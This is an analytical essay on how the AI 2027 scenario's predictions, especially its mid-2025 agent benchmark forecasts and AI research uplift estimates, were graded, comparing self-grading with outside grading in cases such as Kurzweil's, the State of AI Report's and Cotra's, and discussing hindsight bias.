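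A grader who only reports a hit rate discourages specific predictions, because every detail is another chance to miss. Lifland told AXRP that including strange events gives critics more to attack, but that the team probably should have included more of them anyway. Specificity also won the scenario some of its supporters. *AI 2027 Tracker*, a later record of 53 claims, began partly because its maker found the scenario unusually easy to falsify, where most AI forecasting had been "vague enough to claim victory regardless of outcome". The scenario's figures for computing power and revenue are easy to falsify, but its paragraph about stumbling agents is much closer to the kind of forecasting the tracker's maker was complaining about.

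### Horoscopes

Psychologists have studied statements that fit everyone. In 1949 Bertram Forer reported giving 39 students a personality test and then handing each of them what he said was an individual analysis. They all received the same text, which he had put together mostly from a newsstand astrology book. On average, the students rated its accuracy 4.26 on a scale from 0 to 5. Some of its sentences covered opposite possibilities, such as being sociable at some times and reserved at others.

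The paragraph about agents is somewhat two-sided in the same way. It describes agents as impressive but unreliable, and as expensive but used by companies, so an enthusiast and a sceptic can both agree with it. Specific predictions about events fail more easily. In the 1980s the astronomers Roger Culver and Philip Ianna checked about 3,000 specific predictions that American astrologers had published, and found that only about 11% had come true. Many of the correct ones were vague or safe, such as the prediction that tension between East and West would continue.

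The comparison is partly unfair to the AI 2027 team, because Forer's students were judging descriptions of themselves and could be swayed by flattery, while anyone can check what agents cost. But the usual remedy for Forer's effect applies here too. An experimenter can ask people to pick their own description out of several, instead of asking whether a single description fits them. A grader could likewise remove the dates and product names from the paragraph, show it to people who follow AI, and ask which year it describes. Many would probably say 2024, and some might say 2026.

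### Scenery or forecast

The team can reasonably reply that a story starting in the present has to describe the present, and that a forecaster who expects an unremarkable summer should describe one. Nobody offered the high price of agents as a bold forecast. In his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander summed up 2025 and 2026 as a period of "gradually improving AI agents", and the startling events in his summary begin in 2027. Some of the early description also matters later. The account of how companies train models, for example, prepares the reader for the AIs of 2027, which end up with goals that nobody wrote into their rules.

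This justifies including the sentences but not counting them as successes, which the tracker did. The AI Futures Project was more careful. It admitted that the passage on training was easy, and its headline estimate, that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, uses only the numerical predictions. But it listed the training passage and the stumbling agents with its other "Qualitative predictions" and concluded that most of these are on pace. A reader can't tell from that conclusion how many of them could have gone wrong.

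If the safe sentences only set the scene, neither critics nor supporters should count them. Critics then couldn't mark the scenario down for dating the world's first glimpse of AI agents too late. For mid-2025, the grader would be left with the claim about employees, the claims that computer-using agents would struggle to find users and that specialised agents were beginning to transform coding and research, and the two benchmark scores in the footnotes. Agents had reached neither score by the end of August.

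## Why the numerical predictions were disputed too

The two benchmark scores in the mid-2025 chapter should have been easier to grade than a phrase like "like an employee", because a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. OSWorld gives an AI an ordinary computer and asks it to do tasks such as opening a folder or updating a spreadsheet. The score is the percentage of tasks it completes, and a typical person gets about 70%. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems reported in twelve open-source Python projects and since fixed by programmers. The AI gets the problem report and the old code, and it solves a problem only if its changes pass tests it can't see.

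In the footnotes that wingspan used to grade the chapter, Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that agents in mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld and 85% on SWE-bench Verified. Both forecasts were wrong on any reasonable reading of "mid-2025", but people disagreed about how far off they were. *Checking in on AI-2027* calls the OSWorld result "remarkably accurate". The AI Futures Project judged itself more harshly, calling progress on SWE-bench Verified "surprisingly slow".

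### What "mid-2025" meant

In a July 2025 reply to wingspan, Lifland gave the end of August as the deadline because it is two-thirds of the way through the year. He admitted that he had never made this clear and that the middle of the period was also a natural interpretation. The only clue was a side panel on the scenario's web page, where the date for that chapter starts at August 2025. wingspan, who had called the term "fairly ambiguous", gave the predictions until the start of October.

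The deadline matters because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to both forecasts on September 29, 179 days after AI 2027 came out. It scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified and about 61% on a newer version of OSWorld, three or four points below each forecast. If the deadline was July 2, the exact middle of the year, getting this close took about twice the 90 days the forecasters had allowed. If the deadline was the end of August, getting this close took about a fifth longer than the 150 days allowed. If it was the start of October, Sonnet 4.5 arrived just in time.

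The end of August is the fairest of these. "Mid-2025" is ambiguous between several dates, and a speaker can settle an ambiguity by explaining which meaning he intended. Lifland also explained it before that date had passed, so he couldn't have picked it to fit the final result. (It did give his team two more months than the July reading, though he added that waiting probably wouldn't change which way the evidence pointed.)

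### Starting scores and repeated attempts

A grader needs to know a forecast's starting score to judge how badly it missed. A rise to 85% would be trivial from 84% but enormous from 50%. The OSWorld footnote includes a starting score, Operator's 38%, but the SWE-bench footnote doesn't.

Graders have used three starting scores for the benchmark. The best score on its public leaderboard when the scenario came out was 65.4%. Anthropic had reported 70.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The AI Futures Project started from 72% in its own grading but didn't name the model that scored it.

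Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 62% with one try at each problem. To get 70.3%, Anthropic had it make many attempts in parallel and used a separate scoring model to choose which answer to submit. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* doubted that such scores should count, because it was unclear how many attempts Anthropic had used and the answers might have cost more than paying a person. The commenter added that the scoring model might not work on code outside the benchmark's projects. The post's author replied that a benchmark measures what AI can do, regardless of cost, and that before 2025 no amount of money could have bought such a score.

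Either rule is defensible, since an agent can try several times, as long as the grader applies the same rule to the starting score and the final one. A much looser rule would count a problem as solved if any attempt was right, even if the AI couldn't tell which. OpenAI's codex-1 apparently reached 83.86% that way in May 2025, with eight attempts at each problem. That is about a point below the forecast, but few employers would be satisfied if they had to find the correct answer among the eight themselves.

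The choice of rule probably also explains why two graders used different scores for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. The AI Futures Project uses 74.5%, while *Checking in on AI-2027* uses 80%. The AI Futures Project calls its figure the best actual score, although OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 that month.

A simple way to compare these choices is to work out how much of the forecast rise had happened:

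share achieved = (actual score − starting score) / (85 − starting score)

This share differs from the AI Futures Project's pace multiplier, which compares speeds. The team combined these multipliers across many kinds of prediction to reach its overall figure of 65%.

| Starting score | Score by the end of August 2025 | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 72%, the AI Futures Project's figure | 74.5%, Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.19 |
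| 65.4%, top of the public leaderboard | 74.5%, Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.46 |
| 70.3%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with many attempts | 80.2%, Claude Sonnet 4 with many attempts | 0.67 |

The highest share is more than three times the lowest, although every row uses the same forecast and benchmark. The row that starts from 70.3% compares scores of the same kind. The row that starts from 65.4% nearly does, and replacing its final score with the leaderboard's own best of about 75.2% gives 0.50. The 72% start is the most doubtful. If that score came from many attempts, as the 70.3% did, the forecasters compared it with what was probably a one-attempt score and graded themselves too harshly. A fair grader would therefore conclude that agents made between half and two-thirds of the progress the forecasters expected.

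That shortfall is evidence that AI progress slowed, because the forecast was close to a straight-line extension of earlier scores. With one attempt per problem, Anthropic's Sonnet models scored 33.4% in June 2024, 49.0% in October and 62.3% in February 2025, a rise of about 3.6 points a month. Extending that line in April would have given a prediction of about 84% for the end of August. The slowdown came after May, when Claude Sonnet 4 was still on the line at 72.7%.

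### OSWorld or OSWorld-Verified

The OSWorld forecast had a starting score, but the benchmark changed after the scenario came out. A corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, replaced the original, and Sonnet 4.5's score comes from the new version. Taken at face value, that score of 61.4% is 87% of the way from Operator's 38% to the forecast of 65%.

*Checking in on AI-2027* initially compared the OSWorld forecast with scores on a replacement version of the benchmark, without mentioning the change. A commenter objected that the two versions were hugely different, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28% on the original and 35.8% on the replacement. Allowing for this, the commenter estimated that the best score on the original would be perhaps 55.6%, only 65% of the way to the forecast. But Operator's score had fallen from 38% to 31%, which reversed the order of the two systems, so no single adjustment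 could convert one version's scores into the other's. The commenter then withdrew the claim that OSWorld progress was obviously slower than forecast.

On October 3, 33 days after the end of August, a GPT-5 agent that made ten attempts at each task scored 70% on OSWorld-Verified, five points above the forecast. A strict grader could refuse to count this score because the footnote refers to OSWorld, but would then depend on somebody continuing to run the old test with its bugs. Accepting the replacement seems more reasonable, because the forecasters can't have meant to predict how AIs would cope with bugs. But the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Operator each changed by seven or eight points between the two versions, which is more than the margins by which Sonnet 4.5 missed the forecast and the GPT-5 agent beat it.

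A commenter on wingspan's post pointed out that some OSWorld tasks use live websites, which change while the expected answers stay the same, so scores might level off at around 70%. Recorded results can also change. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a post by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked back at a survey in which people predicted scores on specified benchmarks. After writing the post, Epoch AI had to update the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%.

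### Weeks late, or a third slower

*Checking in on AI-2027* concluded that the August predictions had come true in September, late "by weeks, not months". The commenter who had doubted the repeated attempts replied that, even counting them, progress was at least a third slower than forecast. The forecast required a rise of about 15 points from 70.3% in five months, or 3 a month. The actual rise was about 12 points in six months, or 2 a month.

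Both descriptions fit the same scores. The first measures the delay in calendar time and treats 82% as close enough to 85%, while the second measures speed and counts the missing points against the forecast. A month's delay is significant for a forecast that looked only five months ahead, though it would be negligible for one made ten years ahead.

The post's author replied that a third wasn't significant. The really strange events in the scenario begin around January 2027, 21 months after publication. If they took 33% longer, they would arrive after 28 months, in August 2027. But at two-thirds of the speed, they would take 50% longer, not 33%, so 21 months becomes 31.5 and the strange events begin in November 2027. The commenter had made the same point with round numbers, turning two years into three. In July, wingspan had guessed that the benchmark milestones might take twice as long as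 forecast, which would push self-improving AI back to 2029. Lifland agreed that the results should move people toward slightly longer timelines, but thought a few early data points couldn't support much more.

The commenter also warned that the last three points could take a long time. Since May, the best score with many attempts had risen by only 1.8 points, and at that rate agents wouldn't reach 85% for nearly seven months. That was closer to the truth than "weeks". Eight months later, the maker of the *AI 2027 Tracker* returned to the discussion and estimated that agents had crossed 85% roughly ten to twelve months after the target date, and only in scores that weren't strictly comparable. If the target was the end of August, the rise took about fifteen to seventeen months instead of the five the team had expected. Agents did reach 65% on OSWorld within weeks, if OSWorld-Verified counts.

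Three points sounded close because the scale runs from 0 to 100. An agent at 82% fails 90 of the 500 problems, and it has to solve 15 of those to reach 85%. The same thing happened with the survey, whose respondents had predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The result was 81%. The AI Futures Project cited this as another case of slow progress, while Epoch AI judged the survey's median forecast "fairly close". Seven points is a small error on the whole scale but a large one compared with the rise that people were trying to predict.

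### When the test itself is faulty

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had put together in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the 138 had faults in the tests or the problem description serious enough to make the problem extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

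Some tests were too narrow. One problem requires a change to a tool that draws diagrams of code, and its tests look for a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the problem report, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Other tests were too broad. The programmers who fixed one mathematical function dealt with three separate complaints at once, and the tests check all three fixes, but the AI receives only one of the complaints.

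The faulty problems number 82, which is 59.4% of 138. If nobody could legitimately solve any of them, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, below the forecast of 85%. This bound is rough, because OpenAI described some of the faulty problems as extremely difficult rather than impossible. Still, to reach 85%, an agent would have to solve 425 problems, including at least seven of the faulty ones.

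A model might score well on a benchmark because it has seen the answers. SWE-bench Verified uses public code, which many AI companies also train their models on. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. For one of them, the tests require a parameter that the problem description doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the software's release notes.

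Faulty tests push scores down and memorised answers push them up, and nobody has measured the net effect. OpenAI isn't a neutral judge, since it competes with the other companies on the leaderboard. But Epoch AI also rates the benchmark "Flawed" on *SWE-bench Verified*, its page about its own runs. Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500 problems, those it could validate on its own infrastructure. An agent that solved 400 of the 500 but failed all 16 excluded problems would score 80% on the full set and 82.6% on Epoch AI's.

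The forecast was still wrong as stated, because the team predicted that agents would score 85% and they didn't. But the audit weakens the inference from the score to the agents' ability. In the footnote, the forecast illustrates a looser claim, that coding agents would move towards functioning like Devin, and a missed score on a faulty test is weaker evidence against that claim than it seemed in 2025. The test's faults can't explain the whole shortfall, though. An agent scoring 74.5% solves about 372 problems, so even if it solved none of the faulty ones, it failed about 45 sound ones. For the row that starts from 65.4%, lowering the target from 85% to 83.6% raises the share achieved only from 0.46 to 0.50.

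A grader can't easily switch to a better test. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. Even with a flawless replacement, the grader would have to work out which score corresponds to 85% on the old benchmark. When the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario in August 2026, it dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions because they were old, so its new overall estimate no longer included the poor SWE-bench result.

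### Numbers nobody can look up

Benchmark scores are published, but a company that isn't on the stock market has no official daily price. The scenario predicted that the leading AI company would be worth $1 trillion by April 2026. Lifland considered this about on trend, and private trading had put both OpenAI and Anthropic slightly above $1 trillion. A reader preferred official figures, which put OpenAI at $852 billion, and didn't expect $1 trillion until the end of June. The prediction could refer to either kind of price.

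This exchange took place under an article in Steve Newman's newsletter, Second Thoughts, where the main argument was about AI software R&D uplift. Uplift is how many times faster AI makes a company's research on better AI software. With an uplift of 1.5, a company makes three months' progress in two. The scenario has uplift reaching 1.5 early in 2026 and 1.9 by the end of that year. Nobody can look up the actual uplift, because measuring it properly would require a second copy of the company that did the same research without AI.

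People estimate how much AI speeds up research partly from how much it speeds up programmers, and those estimates vary widely. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo put the current speed-up in coding at 2, with a lower bound of about 1.04 from a METR study. In an internal survey that April, Anthropic's staff put theirs at 4. Even an exact figure for coding wouldn't give the speed-up for research as a whole. If coding were half of the work and AI made only that half faster, by a factor of four, research would go 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6 times faster.

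The team's February 2026 grading gave uplift a figure of 17%. Newman, who considered uplift the most important part of the forecast, wrote that it was "only 17% of what they'd predicted at this point". Taken literally, this can't be right, since 17% of the predicted 1.5 is about 0.26, which would mean AI was making research almost four times slower.

Kokotajlo replied that the figure was low because the team had overestimated uplift when it wrote the scenario. He said uplift had since risen about as steeply as expected, but from a lower starting point. Lifland also replied, giving the same reason but adding that 17% meant progress was 17% slower than predicted. That would be a multiplier of 0.83, a fairly good result.

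To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the team believed in April 2025 that uplift was 1.3 and forecast 1.6 for the end of the year. It later decides that uplift in April was actually 1.05 and estimates 1.35 for December.

| What the grader compares | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December's uplift with the forecast uplift | 1.35 / 1.6 | 0.84 |
| The rise since April, from the original estimate of 1.3 | (1.35 − 1.3) / (1.6 − 1.3) | 0.17 |
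| The rise since April, from the revised estimate of 1.05 | (1.35 − 1.05) / (1.6 − 1.3) | 1.00 |

The team almost certainly got its 17% by measuring the rise from its original estimate, and "17% slower" was probably a slip. The AI Futures Project wrote that its uplift estimates for the end of 2025 were similar to its original estimates for the start of the scenario, so there was hardly any rise to count. Its August 2026 update describes the pace of uplift as "so much lower than the others", but a multiplier of 0.83 would have fallen within the overall estimate of 70–90%. In the same comment, Lifland also discussed why the number was "so low".

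Newman thanked them both and corrected his article. His worry still has some merit, because a rising curve that has shifted down reaches any given level later. In the team's newer model of coding speed, the part of the uplift above 1 grows roughly exponentially, and Kokotajlo's median guess is that it doubles every five months. If research uplift behaves the same way, the company in the example is about four months behind schedule, because the part of its uplift above 1 is 0.35 instead of the forecast 0.60. That delay is much smaller than the one that progress at 17% of the expected speed would cause.

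In the comments on its February grading, the AI Futures Project noted that METR's trial, in which developers took 19% longer with AI, hadn't come out when the team wrote the scenario. Without it, the team's estimate of uplift in early 2025 was too high, which "arguably" makes the grade unfairly harsh. This is a reasonable complaint if the grade is meant to measure how well the team foresaw change. It is less reasonable for a reader who wanted to know when AI would make research one and a half times faster, because an error about the present makes that date wrong just as an error about the future does. A grader could report the two errors separately. But the revised figure for early 2025 is the team's own estimate, so anyone who accepts that uplift rose as steeply as forecast is relying on the forecasters for both the starting figure and the later one.

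## How forecasters grade themselves

Forecasters often grade their own work, partly because few other people will go through it line by line. They know what they meant by a vague phrase, while outsiders can only guess, but they also usually want to have been right. Both facts matter for the grades that the AI 2027 team published for its own scenario in February 2026 and revised that August.

### A speed instead of a score

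The AI Futures Project put the numerical claims from the 2025 chapters in a spreadsheet and answered the other claims one passage at a time, using evidence up to the end of 2025. For each of the 15 numerical predictions, the team estimated a pace multiplier, which is 1 if reality is moving at the scenario's speed and 0.5 if it is moving at half that speed.

OpenAI's valuation is an example. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two or three months after publication. OpenAI started at $300 billion and reached $500 billion in October, after about six months. Dividing the scenario's time by the real time gives roughly a third to a half of the predicted pace. In a reply to Newman's article in Second Thoughts, Lifland gave the team's figure as 44%.

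This kind of grade treats a missed prediction as a delay. A strict grader would mark the valuation prediction wrong because OpenAI wasn't worth $500 billion by the end of June. Using a multiplier treats the prediction as right but late, which makes sense only if the world is following the scenario's path. The team's method first checks this by asking whether events are roughly on track or "veering off in a different direction entirely". That check doesn't produce a number, so it depends heavily on the claims without numbers.

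The team's headline estimate that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace depends on how it averaged the multipliers. The mean of all 15 predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. The team instead grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58–66% depending on the method. It explained that seven predictions were about computing power, and that it was much less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about what they could do with it.

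Counting predictions one by one can give a higher overall figure than weighting categories equally. The team judged computing power to be mostly on pace, so suppose all seven computing power predictions had a multiplier of exactly 1. For all 15 predictions to average 0.75, the other eight must average about 0.53. Computing power has 7/15 of the weight, or 47%, when predictions are counted one by one. If it is one of five equal categories, it has 20%, and the overall figure drops to about 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.62.

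In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 84%, from about May 2027 to July 2028. The team had a good reason for choosing 65%, and the choice looks honest because 84% would have made its forecast look more accurate. It was also a comfortable choice, since the team's own timelines had lengthened during 2025.

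### The August revision

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to 70–90% and used 75% as the working figure. At that speed, companies would build an Automated Coder in mid-2027. The team uses this term for an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

The rise from 65% to 75% doesn't show that progress sped up by that much, because the list of predictions changed. The team dropped the mid-2025 benchmarks and its late-2025 predictions about computing power, and it skipped a prediction about the largest Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. Dropping the benchmarks probably raised the score, since progress on SWE-bench had been poor, while dropping the computing predictions probably lowered it. The two headline figures don't show the net effect.

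The team also judged the narrative in the newer chapters. It called the early 2026 chapter "very on-point", noting that its title was "Coding Automation", which is a weak reason. It called the mid-2026 chapter more of a miss, since China had not visibly merged its AI projects as it does in the story. That chapter also describes OpenBrain as secure against cybercrime syndicates and disloyal staff. The team thought that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't deserve that rating because they weren't yet secure against AI agents, but added that their security might look better if it considered only the theft of models.

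Its largest error was on public salience, meaning how much the public has AI on its mind. The team had measured this with a survey, which showed no progress. In the update, the team wondered whether it "should have picked a better operationalization", because AI seemed much more salient than a year before. A commenter replied that this impression came disproportionately from people who get excited or worried about AI. A team member agreed that, without other evidence, people should trust the survey over the team's impressions.

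The same team member suggested that they should perhaps have left salience out, since AI doesn't improve any faster when the public notices it. This argument is sound, and the commenter accepted it. But it came up after the category had scored badly, when dropping the category would have raised the overall score. Nobody had the same reason to look for arguments against a category that had scored well. Motivated grading can work this way even if every argument is correct, and the best protection is to leave the bad result in, as the team did.

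### The claims without numbers

In February the team concluded that most of the claims without numbers were on pace. The verdicts rest on quite different kinds of evidence.

| Claim about 2025 | The team's verdict | What the verdict rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Agents work like employees and take requests through Slack or Teams | Fairly accurate | The "spirit", since few people used them that way |
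| Companies advertise agents as personal assistants, but few people use them | Seems correct | The launch of ChatGPT agent, which showed it booking a trip |
| OpenBrain is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | Race closer than predicted | An estimated lead of 0–2 months |
| Agent-1 is great at helping with AI research | No clear verdict | AI helps a lot with coding, less with the rest |
| Companies update their models frequently instead of finishing them | Confirmed | Several OpenAI models probably share one base, an outsiders' guess |
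| A model could substantially help terrorists to design bioweapons | On track | OpenAI and Anthropic raised their risk levels |
| No more incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024 | Open | Grok's "MechaHitler" episode |

The team deserves credit for its concession about the lead. The 3–9 months appear in a parenthesis that introduces the scenario's fictional company, so the team could have called them a storytelling device. Instead, it treated them as a prediction and marked them down. One reader thought even this was too generous, arguing that no company was in the lead any more because each was ahead in different areas. He asked which company the team thought led by 0–2 months.

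For Agent-1, the team added that it "didn't predict that AIs would be great at all of AI research". That reading is fair but charitable, because a stricter reader could also expect help with choosing and designing experiments. The bioweapons verdict has weaker support. A reader pointed out that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards, and that both companies were acting as a precaution. Their decisions show that they were worried about the danger, but not that a model could substantially help a terrorist.

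A self-grader can also leave things out. The same reader who asked about the lead had understood the scenario to mean that a company would use Agent-1 privately for months while the public had something much worse. He thought the public was actually getting the best coding agents within about a month. One of the team agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it. The omission was probably an honest mistake, but someone who read only the original post would not have known about the miss.

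The team left the claim about extreme incidents open because the scenario's footnote excluded behaviour that users had prompted, and Grok's users had played some part. xAI blamed a change to its own code that made Grok echo users' extremist posts, which suggests that users weren't the main cause. A strict grader would count the claim as a miss, but leaving it open is defensible because the team wrote the exception before the incident.

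### When a forecaster is hard on herself

Forecasters don't always grade themselves generously. In his reply to Newman, Kokotajlo said the team was being "pretty harsh on ourselves" with its low grade for uplift. Readers of the February grading were also a little kinder than the team. One said he would have guessed 75–80%, and another posted an estimate of 70% from ChatGPT. Neither estimate was independent, because the team had already published its 65%.

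Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential 2020 report on when AI might transform the economy, concluded that her forecasts for 2026 had been too cautious. In January she had made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. For each of five areas, she chose an easier task that she considered 80% likely and a harder one that she considered 20% likely. She scored the predictions on August 13 in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

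The harder prediction about mathematics was that an AI would write, from scratch, a paper that could get into a top journal or conference. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs checked by software, and Cotra was ready to say that the prediction had come true. Then several people told her they didn't think the agents could explain their results well enough to write such a paper. She called the prediction ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. She had given it only a 20% chance, so a strict reading would have made her forecast look better.

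The two models clearly disagreed on only one of the ten, whether an AI could organise a child's birthday party for about twenty guests. Fable thought it had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and Sol thought it probably hadn't happened yet. Cotra leaned towards Sol but marked it unclear. An AI grader that reasons about what must have happened by now is making its own forecast. Fable also thought at first that AI had made a coherent four-minute film from a one-paragraph prompt, but when Cotra asked the models for specific examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

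Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but her ten probabilities don't really show this. By August 13, AI had done three of the easier tasks: finishing a Pokémon game, making a simple visual novel (probably), and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. If the chance of success is the same every week, a task with an 80% chance of being done by the end of the year has about a 62% chance of being done by August 13, and a 20% task has about a 12.5% chance. With five tasks at each probability, she should have expected about 3.7 successes by then (5 × 0.62 + 5 × 0.125). There were three, or four if the mathematics paper counts.

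On that measure, her forecasts were about right. The risk probably rises during the year as models improve, which would lower the expected number and put AI slightly ahead, but ten predictions are too few to support a figure as precise as 30–50%. She had other evidence, including a forecast about the length of software tasks that already looked too cautious in early March. She also warned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI as well.

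A forecaster's admission of a mistake is a better reason to trust them when the mistake counts against their broader view. Cotra thinks that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could come very soon and that people are unprepared for it. Finding that AI is ahead of her predictions does not undermine that view, but the same finding would weaken the position of someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near.

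### Ray Kurzweil and the volunteers

The best test of self-grading is to have outsiders grade the same claims. Outsiders did this with the predictions of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist whose 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Like *AI 2027*, it largely describes future years in the present tense, without probabilities.

Kurzweil graded his predictions for 2009 twice in 2010, and the two success rates differed by eight points. In January, replying to a blogger who had listed seven failures, he counted 108 predictions and called 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, for a rate of 94%. In a longer essay that October, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he counted 147 and called 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong. The first two groups add up to 86%, the figure his admirers usually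 quote.

He graded his own predictions charitably. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he defended this by pointing to devices that people carried in pockets and on belt loops, and to small iPods that they wore as pins. He also counted a prediction as essentially correct if it came true a year or two late. He argued that his book made predictions by decade, and that his critics had said he would be wrong by decades or centuries.

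Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published an outside check in January 2013. He divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong and a Reddit forum about the future. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine graded statements. Each got the statements in a different random order, so that people who stopped early wouldn't all have graded the same ones. They marked each statement true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. They made 531 assessments, about three for each statement.

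The verdicts split roughly evenly between right and wrong. Armstrong thought that was pretty good for forecasts made ten years ahead, and it probably is, but it is well below 86%.

Differences in counting could explain only a small part of the gap. Kurzweil might count a prediction with one true half and one false half as "partially correct", while Armstrong might count it as one hit and one miss. Suppose Armstrong got from 147 to 172 by splitting 25 predictions in two, and that all the extra statements were false, along with everything Kurzweil called partially correct or wrong. That would make 25 + 17 + 3 = 45 false statements, or 26% of 172. The volunteers judged far more statements false, so they must have disagreed with Kurzweil about many claims he considered correct.

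The comparison doesn't prove that the volunteers were right. There were only nine of them, they came from two internet forums, and one person made nearly a third of the assessments by grading all 172 statements. Kurzweil had spent his career on technologies such as speech recognition and may have known about products that the volunteers had never heard of. But many of his predictions were about what would be common, so products known only to specialists wouldn't make them true.

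Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. More than half of the verdicts were "strongly false", even though the predictions in the earlier chapter had done decently.

### Half credit

Kurzweil counted his "essentially correct" predictions in full towards his 86% score. A more cautious approach is to give such predictions half a point. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that the investor Nathan Benaich started, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following year's edition grades them. The report gives a partial grade when a prediction was right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as the size of an event or the company involved.

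| Predictions made in | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hits only | Partials as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| All years | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

The choice of rule changes the score by nine points across all 69 predictions, and by 25 points for the 2025 predictions, because half of those were graded partial, compared with about one in seven earlier ones. The 2025 forecasts may have had more conditions that could fail, or the graders may have become more willing to use the middle grade. The totals aren't enough to tell which, but the report gives a reason for every verdict and advises readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion".

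The published reasons suggest that the graders weren't consistently generous. One forecast was that a film made largely with AI would win major audience praise and spark a backlash. A short film won a public vote, and a cinema chain then declined to show it after complaints. The State of AI Report gave this a partial because the film hadn't been shown to have broad acclaim, though a charitable grader could have called it a hit. Another forecast was that opposition to data centres would affect the 2026 elections. It also got a partial, because the opposition had become a campaign issue but the forecast required an effect on the elections.

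The graders were more lenient with the forecast that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard. They marked it a hit because Kimi K3, a Chinese model, came first on a web development leaderboard, though they noted that it didn't lead overall. The forecast's two example leaderboards are both best known for ranking models overall. If the graders had marked it partial, the 2025 result would be 10% counting only hits and 40% with half credit for partials. Changing this one debatable verdict halves the strict score, which is as much a problem with grading only ten claims as with forecasters grading themselves.

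### Hindsight and excuses

Forecasters can misgrade their own predictions without meaning to, because it is hard to remember not knowing something. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. He told some of them that one of the outcomes had happened. They judged that outcome more likely than people who hadn't been told, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. This effect is called hindsight bias, and the participants were largely unaware of it.

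A second experiment, with Ruth Beyth, comes closer to self-grading. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the probabilities of possible events, such as a meeting with Mao. Later they tried to recall their estimates. They tended to remember them as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed hadn't.

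Fischhoff and Beyth could measure the error because the students had written down their probabilities. The AI 2027 team wrote down almost no probabilities for its claims without numbers. When the team says that coding agents were possibly slightly more reliable than it expected, it is relying on its memory of what it expected, which the outcome may have altered.

Philip Tetlock studied what experts do when they can't deny the miss. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and he went back to many of them after the results were in. He lists seven defences that they used:

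- The conditions for the forecast never came about.
- An outside shock got in the way.
- It almost happened.
- Only the timing was off.
- Politics is too unpredictable for the result to mean much.
- It was the right mistake to make.
- Unlikely things sometimes happen.

Any of these defences can be true. For example, experts who had expected Canada to break up could point to Quebec's 1995 independence referendum, which failed by about one percentage point. Tetlock objected that people used the defences unevenly. Experts whose forecasts had failed found them much more convincing than did experts whose forecasts had succeeded, and hardly anyone with a correct forecast volunteered that it had almost been wrong. Many of those who had been wrong remained almost as confident as before in the theories behind their forecasts.

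Three of these self-gradings use the defence about timing, but in different ways. The State of AI Report attributes its misses to "Timing, more than direction". In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Asian chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China, which came true after the deadline. The report still graded the prediction a miss, on the grounds that a forecast has to be able to be wrong about timing. Kurzweil used the same defence to improve his grade. The pace multiplier is in between, because it allows for lateness at first but keeps falling until the event happens, so the defence gradually weakens.

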